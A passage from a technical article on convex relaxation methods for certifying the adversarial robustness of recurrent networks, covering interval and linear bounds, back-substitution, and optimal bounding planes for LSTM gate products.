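# Convex relaxation methods for verifying the robustness of recurrent neural networks

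## Recurrent networks and what a robustness certificate proves

A recurrent neural network (RNN) is a neural network for sequences such as speech, text or sensor readings. It processes one element at a time and keeps a vector of numbers, the hidden state, that carries information from earlier elements to later ones. Like other neural networks, RNNs are vulnerable to adversarial perturbations, which are changes to the input that a person would hardly notice but that change the network's answer. Ryou, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Scalable Polyhedral Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks*, give the example of a speech classifier that correctly labels a recording of "stop" but labels it "go" after an attacker adds a little noise.

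Testing many noisy recordings can reveal such a failure but cannot rule one out, because there are infinitely many ways to perturb a recording. Robustness verification is an attempt to prove that no such failure exists. The methods described here use convex relaxation, which means they replace each non-linear step of the network with a simpler region that contains it, and then compute with that region. In *POPQORN*, Ko, Lyu and colleagues (2019) presented what they believed to be the first guarantees of this kind for recurrent networks.

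### The networks

A plain RNN updates its hidden state at each time step $t$ by

$$h_t = \phi(W_h h_{t-1} + W_x x_t + b).$$

A time step, or frame, is one position in the input sequence together with the state update made there. The vector $x_t$ is the input at that position, and $h_{t-1}$ is the state from the previous one. Training fixes the matrices $W_h$ and $W_x$ and the vector $b$, which are the same at every step. The function $\phi$ acts on each entry separately and is usually tanh, an S-shaped curve that rises from −1 to 1, or ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves other numbers unchanged. The pre-activation is the quantity inside the brackets, to which $\phi$ is applied. In a classifier, an output layer turns the last state into one score per class, $F = W_{\text{out}} h_N + b_{\text{out}}$, and the class with the highest score is the label.

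For a fixed sequence length $N$, unrolling the loop turns a recurrent network into a feed-forward network with one layer per time step, all sharing the same weights. Hamelbeck and Schiffer (2025), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification for Recurrent Neural Networks via Convex Relaxation*, use unrolling to follow a perturbation through time, and most verifiers for RNNs begin the same way. The computation these methods require therefore grows with the length of the sequence.

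A plain RNN recomputes its whole state at every step, which makes it hard to hold on to old information. The long short-term memory network (LSTM) adds another vector, the cell state $c_t$, and controls what enters and leaves it with gates:

$$
\begin{aligned}
f_t &= \sigma(W_f[h_{t-1},x_t]+b_f), & i_t &= \sigma(W_i[h_{t-1},x_t]+b_i),\\
o_t &= \sigma(W_o[h_{t-1},x_t]+b_o), & \tilde c_t &= \tanh(W_c[h_{t-1},x_t]+b_c),\\
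c_t &= f_t \odot c_{t-1} + i_t \odot \tilde c_t, & h_t &= o_t \odot \tanh(c_t).
\end{aligned}
$$

The sigmoid $\sigma$ takes values between 0 and 1, so a gate controls how much of a signal passes through, and $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. The forget gate $f_t$ sets how much of the old cell state is kept. The candidate $\tilde c_t$ is new content, and the input gate $i_t$ sets how much of it enters the cell. The output gate $o_t$ sets how much of the cell state enters the hidden state, which the next step and the output layer receive.

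A gated recurrent unit (GRU) has no separate cell state, so it carries all its memory in the hidden state. Each new hidden state is a weighted average of the old state and a candidate state. One gate sets the weights, and another sets how much of the old state goes into the candidate.

### Which perturbations are allowed

Proving robustness requires a precise definition of what an attacker may do. Let $x_0^{(1)},\dots,x_0^{(m)}$ be the frames of the original input. Ko and colleagues allow any sequence in which each frame $x^{(k)}$ satisfies $\|x^{(k)}-x_0^{(k)}\|_p \le \epsilon$. The $\ell_\infty$ norm measures the largest absolute change to any single entry, the $\ell_2$ norm measures the Euclidean length of the change, and the $\ell_1$ norm measures the sum of the absolute changes.

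The perturbation may affect every frame, which suits camera noise or background hum in a recording. It may also affect only one frame, which suits text, where the attack a reader is least likely to notice may change a single word. The same $\epsilon$ allows very different amounts of total distortion in the two settings. If all $m$ frames can change, the total distortion can reach $m^{1/p}\epsilon$ rather than $\epsilon$, which in the $\ell_2$ norm with 14 frames is about $3.7\epsilon$.

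The starting state $h_0$ is normally fixed. Hamelbeck and Schiffer let it vary as well, because they work on control systems that often restart their model, possibly from a slightly wrong state.

### Margin and certificate

For an input with true label $j$, the margin against a rival label $i$ is the true label's score minus the rival's, $F_j(X)-F_i(X)$. A certificate proves that no allowed perturbation changes the label, which holds if the margin is positive for every rival and every allowed $X$.

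Verification therefore means minimising the margin over the perturbation set, and a lower bound on that minimum is enough if it is above zero. *Robustness Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks with Abstraction Refinement* (Lin and Hong, 2026) bounds the two scores separately and checks that the lowest possible $F_j$ exceeds the highest possible $F_i$. This test is valid, but it can fail even when the margin is always positive. If the true class's score ranges from 1 to 3 and the rival's score is always exactly one lower, the margin is always 1, but the test fails because the separate ranges overlap.

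A certificate of this kind is a deterministic guarantee for one input and one perturbation set. It does not cover other recordings, or the same recording at a larger $\epsilon$. *Randomised smoothing*, a different approach that *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) mentions alongside these verifiers, gives only a probabilistic guarantee.

### Sound, complete, and why nobody asks for both

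A verifier is sound if it never certifies a non-robust input. It is complete if, given enough time, it certifies every robust input. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) let a verifier answer "true", "false" or "unknown". A sound but incomplete verifier may answer "unknown" for a robust input. Verifiers for recurrent networks are usually of this kind because complete verification takes a lot of computation.

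For networks built from ReLU, deciding robustness is NP-complete, and the running time of exact solvers grows very quickly with the number of neurons. Sigmoid and tanh networks are harder to verify. In *DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem*, Isac, Zohar and colleagues (2023) proved that an algorithm can settle every verification question about these networks if and only if the theory of the real numbers with addition, multiplication and the exponential function is decidable. Alfred Tarski asked in the 1950s whether it is. A positive answer would follow from Schanuel's conjecture in number theory, but *Tameness and Complexity in Quantum Field Theory and Gravity* (2026) still lists decidability as a conjecture. Isac and colleagues knew of no algorithm guaranteed to finish with a correct answer on such networks. If one tolerates a small error in the computed output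 range, the problem becomes NP-complete, which is still too hard to make exact verification practical for a long sequence.

In nearly all of this literature, "sound" means that the proofs hold for the network as a mathematical function on real numbers. They may not hold for the deployed network, which runs in floating-point arithmetic, where the order of operations can change the result. In double precision, rounding downwards, $2^{53}+1-2^{53}$ comes out as 0 and $2^{53}-2^{53}+1$ as 1. Szász and colleagues built networks with hidden behaviour that only such differences trigger, and every verifier they tested missed it. Those networks were malicious by design, so this does not mean that ordinary certificates are usually wrong.

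### Certified radius and attack limit

A verifier that answers for one $\epsilon$ can also search for the largest $\epsilon$ it can handle. Ko and colleagues do this by binary search: raise $\epsilon$ when the certificate goes through, lower it when it does not. The result is the certified radius. (Other work fixes $\epsilon$ and reports the certified share, the percentage of tested inputs that the method certifies at that size, usually counting only inputs the network classified correctly to begin with.)

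An attack approaches from the other side. When it finds a perturbation that changes the label, the size of that perturbation is an upper limit on how robust the input can be. The smallest harmful perturbation lies somewhere between the two numbers, and the interval can be wide. Ko and colleagues measured both on LSTMs with 32 hidden units that classify handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset, with every frame perturbed in the $\ell_\infty$ norm:

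| Frames | Average certified radius | Average attack limit | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.0202 | 0.2546 | 13 |
| 7 | 0.0165 | 0.2635 | 16 |
| 14 | 0.0099 | 0.3148 | 32 |

Either loose bounds or a weak attack could produce such a gap, and the figures aren't enough to tell which. But the certified radius halves as the input grows from 4 frames to 14, while the attack limit rises, as one would expect if the bounds lose precision at every step.

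The same experiments included an unproven estimate of the smallest harmful perturbation. This estimate can be too large, although it is closer to the attack limit than the certified radius is and so looks more informative. For a plain RNN with 14 frames and 64 hidden units, the estimate averages 2.60 in the $\ell_1$ norm, while the attack limit averages 2.11. On at least some inputs, then, the estimate was larger than a perturbation already known to work, which cannot happen with a certified radius from a sound method.

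### Tanh between two lines

A relaxation replaces the graph of a non-linear function with a larger set that contains it and is easier to work with. A convex relaxation uses a convex set, meaning one that contains the line segment between any two of its points.

If the values entering a tanh function are known to lie between −1 and 1, the curve stays in the strip between the parallel lines $0.42x+0.342$ and $0.42x-0.342$. It touches or nearly touches the upper line at the right end of the interval and the lower line at the left. The limits −1 and 1 are the pre-activation bounds, the lowest and highest values that can enter the function under the allowed perturbations. The verifier replaces the curve with the strip. This is sound because the strip contains every output tanh can produce on that interval, so if the margin is positive for everything in the strip, it is positive for the network.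 The strip also contains outputs that tanh never produces, and if one of these makes the margin negative, the attempt fails even though the input may be robust.

How much the strip overstates depends heavily on the interval. In the example above, the vertical gap is about 0.68 everywhere. On the interval from 0 to 1, the curve bends only one way, so the chord can bound it from below and the tangent at 0.5 can bound it from above. These two lines are never more than 0.1 apart. This is why Lin and Hong single out intervals that cross zero as the main cause of failed certificates. Refinement means tightening a relaxation after a first attempt has failed, for instance by cutting such an interval in two.

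### What recurrence adds

Convex relaxation methods were first used on feed-forward networks and have to be adapted for RNNs. Verifiers for feed-forward networks typically assume that the whole input enters at the first layer. An RNN receives a new perturbed frame at every step, so a bound on its output has to account for perturbations that have passed through the state update different numbers of times.

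Errors also feed back through the state. A loose bound on $h_1$ widens the pre-activation bounds at step 2, which makes the lines there looser, and so on to the end of the sequence. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts*, show how large the error can become for the method that needs the least computation, which stores only a lowest and a highest value for each entry of the state. They take a two-dimensional linear update that rotates the state and shrinks it by about 15% per step. With inputs of size at most $\epsilon$, the true state's length never exceeds about $4.7\epsilon$, but the computed interval for each entry has radius $2.5\epsilon(1.2^t-1)$, which is about $93\epsilon$ after 20 steps and grows without limit. Intervals can't represent how the two entries vary together, so each rotation adds to the error. The paper also gives an LSTM with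 two hidden units whose true states stay within a range proportional to $\epsilon$, while the intervals settle at a width of at least 0.94 however small $\epsilon$ is. That is nearly half the possible range, since hidden states lie between −1 and 1.

Linear bounds track how the state depends on the inputs, and they would handle the rotating example exactly because it is entirely linear. They lose precision at the non-linear steps, and in an LSTM the difficult ones are products. The term $f_t \odot c_{t-1}$ has the form $\sigma(x)\cdot y$, while $i_t \odot \tilde c_t$ and $o_t \odot \tanh(c_t)$ have the form $\sigma(x)\cdot\tanh(y)$. Both factors in each product vary under the perturbation. In *Tighter Truncated Rectangular Prism Approximation for RNN Robustness Verification*, Lin, Chen and colleagues (2025) identify these products as the key difficulty in verifying an LSTM. An LSTM with 32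 hidden units and 14 frames has up to 1,344 such products for each input to be certified.

### Two ways to find a plane

A gate product is a function of two variables, so it has to be bounded by planes instead of lines. The bounds on $x$ and $y$ define a rectangle, and the graph of the product is a curved surface over it. A bounding plane is the graph of a linear function $Ax+By+C$ that lies wholly below or wholly above the surface on that rectangle. Such planes always exist, because a horizontal plane at the surface's lowest or highest point meets this condition. Tilted planes can follow the surface more closely, but Ryou and colleagues point out that there is no formula for the best tilt, so a verifier has to search for it numerically.

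The search can use two general tools, gradient descent and linear programming. Gradient descent starts from a guess and repeatedly takes a small step in the direction that reduces the quantity being minimised fastest. It needs little more than a function whose slope can be computed, but it may stop at a local minimum that is not the lowest. Linear programming minimises or maximises a linear expression subject to a list of linear inequalities. It applies to fewer problems, but standard solvers find the true optimum for the ones it covers.

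POPQORN, a verifier by Ko and colleagues, chooses $A$, $B$ and $C$ by solving a constrained optimisation problem with gradient descent. PROVER, a verifier by Ryou and colleagues, samples points in the rectangle and uses a linear programme to find the plane that stays on the correct side of the surface at those points with the smallest total gap. It then shifts the plane so that it also stays on the correct side between the points.

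## Carrying linear bounds back through the time steps

A plain recurrent network contains no gate products, so lines are enough to enclose its non-linear steps. This makes it the simplest setting for showing how a verifier uses back-substitution to turn bounds on single units into a bound on the margin. The verifier starts at the output and replaces each quantity with a linear bound on it, working back one time step at a time until only the inputs remain. *Automatic Perturbation Analysis for Scalable Certified Robustness and Beyond* (Xu, Shi and colleagues, 2020) names CROWN and DeepPoly, two verifiers for feed-forward networks, as the representative versions of this technique. POPQORN extends CROWN to recurrent networks, and PROVER builds on DeepPoly.

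### A network with two time steps

Write $y_t = W_h h_{t-1} + W_x x_t + b$ for the pre-activation at step $t$, so that $h_t = \phi(y_t)$. After two steps, the margin of the true label $j$ over a rival $i$ is

$$m = c\,h_2 + d,$$

where $c$ is row $j$ of $W_{\text{out}}$ minus row $i$, and $d$ is the matching difference of the output biases. Suppose for now that the verifier already has pre-activation bounds for every unit. It can then enclose the activation of unit $r$ at step $t$ between two lines:

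$$\alpha^L_{t,r}\,v + \beta^L_{t,r} \;\le\; \phi(v) \;\le\; \alpha^U_{t,r}\,v + \beta^U_{t,r}.$$

A lower bound on $m$ needs a lower bound on each term $c_r\,\phi(y_{2,r})$. If $c_r$ is positive, the lower line gives one. If $c_r$ is negative, multiplying by it reverses the inequality, so the verifier has to use the upper line instead. Let $\alpha_{2,r}$ and $\beta_{2,r}$ be the slope and intercept of whichever line the sign selects. Then

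$$m \;\ge\; \Lambda_2\, y_2 + \eta_2 + d, \qquad \Lambda_{2,r} = c_r\,\alpha_{2,r}, \qquad \eta_2 = \sum_r c_r\,\beta_{2,r}.$$

The next move is to put the definition of $y_2$ back in, which loses nothing:

$$m \;\ge\; \Lambda_2 W_h\, h_1 + \Lambda_2 W_x\, x_2 + \Lambda_2 b + \eta_2 + d.$$

The frame $x_2$ now enters linearly and needs no further work. The only non-linear quantity left is $h_1$, and its coefficients $\Lambda_2 W_h$ play the part that $c$ played before. Their signs choose the lines at step 1, and the same two moves lead to

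$$m \;\ge\; \Lambda_1 W_h\, h_0 + \sum_{t=1}^{2}\left(\Lambda_t W_x\, x_t + \Lambda_t b + \eta_t\right) + d.$$

The right-hand side is linear in the frames, so its minimum over the perturbation set has a formula. Hölder's inequality states that if $\|\delta\|_p \le \epsilon$, then $a\cdot\delta$ is never below $-\epsilon\|a\|_q$, where $1/p + 1/q = 1$, and some allowed $\delta$ reaches that value. With $x_0^{(t)}$ for the original frames, the final bound is

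$$m \;\ge\; \Lambda_1 W_h\, h_0 + \sum_{t=1}^{2}\left(\Lambda_t W_x\, x_0^{(t)} - \epsilon\,\|\Lambda_t W_x\|_q + \Lambda_t b + \eta_t\right) + d.$$

For the $\ell_\infty$ norm, $q = 1$, and the penalty for each frame is $\epsilon$ times the sum of the absolute values of its coefficients. If the attacker may change only one frame, the penalties for the others are zero. A longer sequence requires more repetitions of the same two operations. The calculation loses precision only where a line replaces $\phi$.

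The bounding lines can be chosen in more than one way. *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (Zhang, Weng and colleagues, 2018), which introduced CROWN, uses the tangent and chord from the earlier tanh example whenever the interval lies on one side of zero. When the interval crosses zero, the upper line starts at the left end of the curve and is tangent to it at a point to the right of zero. The lower line starts at the right end and is tangent to the curve at a point to the left of zero. Binary search finds both tangent points.

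For a ReLU unit whose interval $[l,u]$ crosses zero, the usual upper bound is the line joining the two ends of the graph, and any line through the origin with a slope between 0 and 1 is a valid lower bound. Zhang and colleagues choose slope 1 if $u \ge |l|$ and slope 0 otherwise, which minimizes the area between the line and the function. On large feed-forward networks, this choice gave certified radii 19% to 26% larger than an earlier method that always made the two lines parallel. Lin and Hong's recurrent verifier still uses parallel lines, so it may be possible to tighten its starting bounds for ReLU networks a little.

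Researchers used to repeat derivations like this one by hand for every new architecture. Xu and colleagues automated the work with a program that goes backwards through any network's graph of operations, much as training software does when it computes gradients. Where one quantity feeds several later operations, the program processes all of them and adds up their coefficients before going further back. For an unrolled recurrent network, nobody has to derive the formulas for a new kind of cell as long as the program has linear bounds for each elementary operation in the cell.

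### Two units that cancel

Linear bounds keep only some of the information about the units they bound. For example, suppose two units both compute $\tanh(x)$ for the same $x$ between −0.5 and 0.5, and the next step subtracts one output from the other. The true result is always 0.

Interval arithmetic stores only each unit's range, −0.462 to 0.462, so it must allow for one unit being at the top of its range while the other is at the bottom. The resulting range is ±0.924.

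Now enclose each tanh between the lines $0.786x + 0.069$ and $0.786x - 0.069$, whose slope is that of the curve at the two ends of the interval. For an upper bound on the difference, the unit with coefficient +1 takes its upper line and the unit with coefficient −1 takes its lower line:

$$(0.786x + 0.069) - (0.786x - 0.069) = 0.138.$$

The lower bound is −0.138 by the same argument. The terms in $x$ cancel because both lines reflect that the units rise and fall together, but the offsets remain because the relaxation treats each unit's distance from its line as independent of the other's. With the tangent lines of Zhang and colleagues, the slope is about 0.943 and the offset about 0.009, so the bounds tighten to about ±0.018. No pair of lines chosen for each unit separately could bring them to 0, because the curve is not straight.

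A verifier that bounds two scores separately, as Ko and colleagues do in POPQORN, loses this cancellation. The derivation above keeps it by encoding the score difference in $c$ from the start, as Zhang and colleagues suggest.

The direction in which bounds are propagated also affects how tight they are. Xu and colleagues also describe a forward mode, which starts at the inputs and stores a lower and an upper bound for every intermediate quantity, each a linear function of the input. Suppose a unit's value reaches the output along two paths, with coefficient +1 on one and −1 on the other. Back-substitution adds the coefficients to get 0, so the unit drops out without introducing any error. Forward mode has already replaced the unit with its two bounds by then, so the gap between them remains in the output bounds.

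### Finding the intervals first

The derivation assumed that the verifier already has the pre-activation bounds, which determine which lines are valid. A line that bounds tanh on one interval may cross the curve on a wider one. The verifier therefore has to compute these bounds forward through the sequence before it can make the final backward pass from the margin.

At step 1, with a fixed starting state, $y_1$ is a linear function of $x_1$, and Hölder's inequality gives its exact range. Those ranges determine the lines for $h_1$. To find the range of $y_2$, the verifier treats each entry of $y_2$ as if it were the output and substitutes back through step 1, once for the lower end and once for the upper. For $y_3$, it substitutes back through steps 2 and 1, and so on. Ryou and colleagues also use back-substitution in PROVER, both to find the intervals that enter each non-linear operation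 and to bound the final difference between scores.

The running time follows from this triangle of passes. Zhang and colleagues give it as $O(m^2n^3)$ for $m$ layers of $n$ units. Every time step in an unrolled network counts as a layer, so doubling the sequence length takes about four times as much work. Sharing weights across time doesn't reduce this, since the intervals and the lines differ from step to step. Finding a certified radius takes longer still, because the slopes and intercepts all change with $\epsilon$. The final bound therefore can't be solved for $\epsilon$ directly, and each trial value in the binary search starts again from step 1.

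Ko and colleagues report timings for LSTMs, which also require a numerical search for planes. On a server with 16 GPUs, certifying 1,000 inputs took about 4 hours with 4 frames and a day with 14. The time grew 6-fold while the number of frames grew 3.5-fold, so the growth was between linear and quadratic. This would make sense if the search for planes took much of the time, because the number of products to enclose grows only linearly with the number of frames.

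A faster option is to compute the pre-activation bounds with interval arithmetic and use back-substitution only once, for the margin. The work then grows linearly with sequence length. However, the intervals may become so wide that the lines built on them are useless, as happens on long sequences in gated networks (see the end of this section).

### How the error grows with length

The gap between the two lines at an early step enters the bound on the margin directly, multiplied by the coefficient that back-substitution has carried to that unit. It also widens the intervals at later steps, which loosens the lines there more than proportionally. For parallel lines around tanh, doubling the interval from [−0.5, 0.5] to [−1, 1] increases the offset about five times, from 0.069 to 0.342.

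The MNIST experiments of Ko and colleagues also covered plain tanh networks with 32 hidden units, under the same $\ell_\infty$ perturbations as the LSTMs:

| Time steps | Average certified radius | Average attack distance | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.0190 | 0.2561 | 13 |
| 7 | 0.0131 | 0.2424 | 19 |
| 14 | 0.0083 | 0.2891 | 35 |

In the paper's tables, "layers" means time steps, so a "14 layer" network is a single recurrent layer that reads 14 frames. Other papers, including that of Ryou and colleagues, use "layers" in its ordinary sense and treat the number of frames as a separate quantity.

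As with the LSTMs, the certified radius falls by more than half between 4 and 14 steps, while the attack distance shows no such decline. The ratio of attack distance to certified radius grows about as fast as it does for the LSTMs. Gate products are therefore not the only reason long sequences are hard to certify. However, a separate network was trained for each length, so part of the drop may come from differences between the networks.

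Under the $\ell_2$ norm, the attack distance also shrinks, from 1.377 at 4 steps to 1.030 at 7 and 0.758 at 14. This is mostly because the distance is measured per frame, and with more frames each one holds fewer of the image's 784 pixels. Measured as total distortion over all frames, the attack distance stays between 2.7 and 2.9 at all three lengths, while the certified distance drops from 0.41 to 0.28 and then to 0.18. The $\ell_\infty$ norm avoids this problem because each pixel may change by $\epsilon$ regardless of the number of frames.

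PROVER also certifies fewer inputs as sequences get longer. For LSTMs with 32 hidden units and $\epsilon = 0.01$, Ryou and colleagues certified 91% of the tested inputs at 4 frames but only 63% at 7. Widening the network did not reduce the certified share, which was 95% with 4 frames and 128 units.

They also perturbed one frame at a time and found smaller certified radii for early frames than for late ones. They attribute this to approximation error, since the error from frame 1 passes through every later step while the error from the last frame affects only the end. That is probably part of the reason, but Ko and colleagues saw a similar pattern on sequences of pen strokes and explained it by the task. Moving an early point shifts everything drawn after it, so it may change the digit's shape more than moving a late one. Both effects would shrink the certified radius, and neither experiment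 separates them.

### Recurrences that intervals can follow

Back-substitution takes a lot of computation for sequences of hundreds or thousands of elements, whereas plain intervals need a fixed amount of work per element and no second pass. In a November 2026 study, Xie and Alanwar show that whether intervals are adequate depends on how the recurrence combines old information, and that some modern architectures are much better suited to intervals than LSTMs are.

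The problem is again cancellation. In their rotating example, the update matrix is

$$U = 0.6\begin{pmatrix}1 & 1\\ -1 & 1\end{pmatrix}.$$

Over two steps, the first entry of the state affects itself through two paths, which contribute $0.36$ and $-0.36$, so the true effect is 0. Interval arithmetic adds the absolute values and gets 0.72. In general, it computes the widths of the intervals as if every matrix entry were replaced by its absolute value. For fixed matrices, the intervals remain as tight as possible only if this replacement doesn't change the size of the accumulated effect of the uncertain inputs.

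It makes no difference if each entry of the state evolves by itself with a non-negative factor:

$$h_{t} = a_{t}\,h_{t-1} + u_{t}, \qquad 0 \le a_{t} < 1.$$

A higher previous state then always gives a higher new state. The highest state the network can reach at step $t$ comes from the highest one at step $t-1$, and the lowest comes from the lowest, so both ends of the interval are reachable, given the ranges of $a_t$ and $u_t$. The interval's width also levels off. If $a$ is fixed at 0.9 and each step adds an uncertainty of $\pm\epsilon$, the interval never exceeds $\pm10\epsilon$, however long the sequence is.

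Mamba, a state-space model that processes long texts with a fixed-size state, has this form. So do minGRU, a simplified GRU, and real-valued versions of S4D, an earlier state-space model. In all of them, $a_t$ and $u_t$ depend on recent inputs but never on the state. The intervals for $a_t$ and $u_t$ may still be too wide because the network computes them with ordinary non-linear layers. However, the recurrence within a layer adds no looseness.

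Xie and Alanwar tested this on small two-layer models that classify film reviews. They defined looseness as the margin lost to interval bounds divided by the loss that the model's true sensitivity to tiny changes would imply, so 1 is close to ideal. They then put neutral text in front of each review and perturbed the whole input slightly. No theorem predicts that looseness stays roughly constant as this text grows, but for all ten non-negative models, lengthening it from 256 to 4,096 words changed the median looseness by a factor of only 0.69 to 1.06.

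The looseness can stay flat and still be large. It ranged from 508 to about 178,000 in the normally trained models, and only training aimed at certification brought it down to around 2. When each number that represents a word could change by at most $10^{-8}$, the intervals certified 84% to 93.5% of the reviews in the limit of an infinitely long repeated context. A more useful certificate, which holds for every number of repetitions at once, covered at most 0.5%.

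Training can improve on this, but the improvement may not extend to longer inputs. In Mamba and minGRU, everything added to a state entry is multiplied by about $1-a$. If the uncertainty added per step is $(1-a)w$, the interval has radius $(1-a^K)w$ after $K$ steps and $w$ in the limit. After 512 words, the radius has reached nearly all of $w$ for $a = 0.99$, but only 5% of it for $a = 0.9999$. A training procedure that measures robustness on 512-word documents can therefore lower its loss by moving $a$ closer to 1, without making the model any more robust on longer inputs.

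Xie and Alanwar avoided this by training on the certificate for every number of repetitions and limiting how slow the state may become. Their minGRU-type models then reached 83.7% accuracy, and that certificate held on 72.2% of reviews when an attacker could swap words for near-synonyms. For Mamba, the same training reduced accuracy to below 78% in two of three runs. The resulting models also forget quickly. After 4,096 neutral words, they showed no detectable trace of the review in their output, so the certificate is partly easier to meet with a short memory.

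Some state-space models use complex numbers for $a_t$, and multiplying by a complex number rotates the state. Bounding the real and imaginary parts with separate intervals gives a rectangle, which fails as in the rotating example. In two trained models of this type, the looseness was about $10^{65}$ even with no added text. Disks avoid this problem because a rotated disk is still a disk. With disks and the same weights and reviews, the looseness stayed between 5,200 and 6,200 as the amount of added text increased to the infinite limit. The shape of the bounds therefore caused the failure, rather than any instability in the models.

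LSTMs and GRUs have no such simple remedy, because their gates combine all the entries of the hidden state using positive and negative weights. On the median review, the trained gated models contracted, meaning that small differences between states died out over time, but the interval bounds widened by a factor of 1.2 to 2.3 per word. Xie and Alanwar perturbed a single word and measured how the certified radius changed with the word's distance from the end of the text. Within 16 steps, the median radius from intervals had fallen to about a ten-thousandth or less of its value for the last word, and from 128 steps on there were no certificates. In Mamba, the radius grew with distance, as it should when older words matter less.

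They also ran linear bounds on the gated models, using 20 reviews for each of three training runs. At a distance of 64 words, intervals certified nothing, and neither did combining interval pre-activation bounds with one backward pass, which takes less compute than full back-substitution. Full back-substitution, which also uses linear bounds for the intermediate steps, certified a radius at least a tenth as large as the last word's on every review. A single bound took 160 to 181 seconds.

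## What makes a bounding plane tight for a gate product

Back-substitution works the same way in an LSTM, except that the verifier must also choose bounding planes for each gate product, and infinitely many planes are valid. Verifiers usually choose the plane that minimises the volume between it and the surface. This volume is easy to work with, but it doesn't depend on the plane's tilt, which often determines whether certification succeeds.

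### Surfaces that bend both ways

Gate products are harder to bound from below with a plane than convex or concave functions, because they are usually neither. Every tangent plane to a convex function lies below it, and a plane that lies below a concave function at the four corners of a rectangle lies below it everywhere on the rectangle.

The surface of a function $f$ is a saddle, bending upwards in one direction and downwards in another, wherever its second derivatives make $f_{xx}f_{yy}-f_{xy}^2$ negative. For $\sigma(x)\cdot y$, Ryou and colleagues calculate this quantity as $-\big(\sigma(x)(1-\sigma(x))\big)^2$, which is negative everywhere. The product is therefore neither convex nor concave on any rectangle.

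For $\sigma(x)\cdot\tanh(y)$ it depends on the rectangle. With $s=\sigma(x)$ and $t=\tanh(y)$, the quantity has the same sign as

$$2t^2(2s-1)-(1-s)(1-t^2).$$

This is negative whenever $x\le 0$ and whenever $y=0$, so the surface is a saddle there. The surface is either concave or convex where the gate is well open and the tanh is far from zero. For example, it is concave if $x$ and $y$ are both above 1, and convex if $x$ is above 1 and $y$ is below −1. Any rectangle on which $y$ can take either sign includes saddle points.

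The plain product $xy$ is also a saddle, but its best bounding planes have a formula. *Robustness Verification for Transformers* (2020) derives it for transformers, whose attention layers multiply varying quantities. On the rectangle $[l_x,u_x]\times[l_y,u_y]$, one best lower plane is $l_y x + l_x y - l_x l_y$. Because $xy$ is linear along each edge of the rectangle, the derivation only has to check the corners.

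The surface of a gate product follows a sigmoid or tanh curve along each edge of the rectangle. The best plane may touch the surface at a corner, partway along an edge or inside the rectangle, depending on the bounds. Even on a single edge, finding a tangent through one end of a sigmoid means solving an equation that contains both $x$ and $e^x$, which CROWN does by binary search. For a lower plane under $\sigma(x)\cdot\tanh(y)$, Ryou and colleagues count six unknowns: the plane's three coefficients, the two coordinates of a point of contact and a multiplier that enforces the constraint. The best plane therefore has no general formula, although there is a useful exception, described below.

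### Volume depends only on the height at the centre

Let $R$ be the rectangle and $P(x,y)=Ax+By+C$ a plane below the surface. The volume between them is

$$V=\iint_R \big(f(x,y)-P(x,y)\big)\,dx\,dy .$$

The best lower plane by this measure minimises $V$ while staying below $f$ on all of $R$. For an upper plane, the difference has the opposite sign.

Let $(x_m,y_m)$ be the centre of the rectangle. The plane can be written as its height there plus two terms for the tilt:

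$$P(x,y)=P(x_m,y_m)+A(x-x_m)+B(y-y_m).$$

For every point to the right of the centre there is a matching point equally far to the left, so the term with $A$ integrates to zero. The term with $B$ does too. If $|R|$ is the area of the rectangle, this leaves

$$V=\iint_R f\,dx\,dy-|R|\,P(x_m,y_m).$$

The integral of $f$ is the same for every plane, so minimising the volume means making the plane as high as possible at the centre while keeping it below the surface everywhere.

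Lin and colleagues prove the corresponding result for the space between the two planes, whose volume is the area of the rectangle times the vertical distance between the planes at the centre. They also state it for every convex polygon, using the average height at the corners, but that version fails for some trapezoids. It does hold for the rectangles and triangles that verifiers use. Minimising the joint volume gives the same result as minimising each gap separately, because neither plane appears in the other's constraints, although Lin and colleagues describe the joint volume as a way of linking the two planes.

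*Certifying Robustness of Convolutional Neural Networks with Tight Linear Approximation* (Xiao, Bai and colleagues, 2022) uses the rule in any number of dimensions to bound max-pooling, which outputs the largest of several values.

### The convex envelope and its creases

The convex envelope of $f$ is the largest convex function that lies nowhere above $f$ on the rectangle. A plane is convex, so any plane below $f$ also lies below the envelope. At any point inside the rectangle, some plane below the envelope touches it. The best lower planes, those highest at the centre, are therefore exactly the ones that touch the envelope there. For upper planes, the corresponding function is the smallest concave function that lies nowhere below $f$.

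If the envelope is smooth at the centre, only one plane touches it there without crossing it. If the envelope has a crease at the centre, many planes do, and they all leave the same volume between the plane and the gate product.

Xiao and colleagues give two sufficient conditions for a bounding plane to be optimal, so a verifier can check a plane without computing the whole envelope. A plane is optimal if it is tangent to $f$ at the centre and stays on the correct side of the surface. A bounding plane is also optimal if it touches the surface at two points and the line segment between them passes through the centre. No valid lower plane can be higher at either point, so none can be higher anywhere on the segment, including at the centre.

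The condition on two points gives a lower bounding plane for $\sigma(x)\cdot y$ when the range of $y$ includes zero. This plane is constant in $x$ and rises linearly in $y$ from $\sigma(u_x)\,l_y$ at $y=l_y$ to $\sigma(l_x)\,u_y$ at $y=u_y$. It lies on or below the product along both of those edges, because opening the gate wider increases the product when $y$ is positive and decreases it when $y$ is negative. It also stays on or below the product between the edges, because $\sigma(x)\cdot y$ is linear in $y$. The plane touches the surface at two opposite corners, so no other lower bounding plane leaves a smaller volume between itself and the surface.

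This formula does not settle which plane to use, because other planes do equally well. For $x$ between −2 and 2 and $y$ between −1 and 1, the planes

$$-0.381+Ax+(0.5+2A)\,y,\qquad -0.105\le A\le 0.105,$$

all have the smallest possible volume. The one that ignores $x$ is the case $A=0$. If $y$ cannot be zero, or if the second factor is a tanh with a wide range, the points of contact can move away from the corners and the formula no longer applies.

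### Planes of equal volume can give different certificates

The product $xy$ on the square $[-1,1]^2$ shows how much the choice between equally good planes can matter. Since $(x+1)(y+1)$ and $(1-x)(1-y)$ are never negative on the square,

$$xy\ge -x-y-1 \qquad\text{and}\qquad xy\ge x+y-1 .$$

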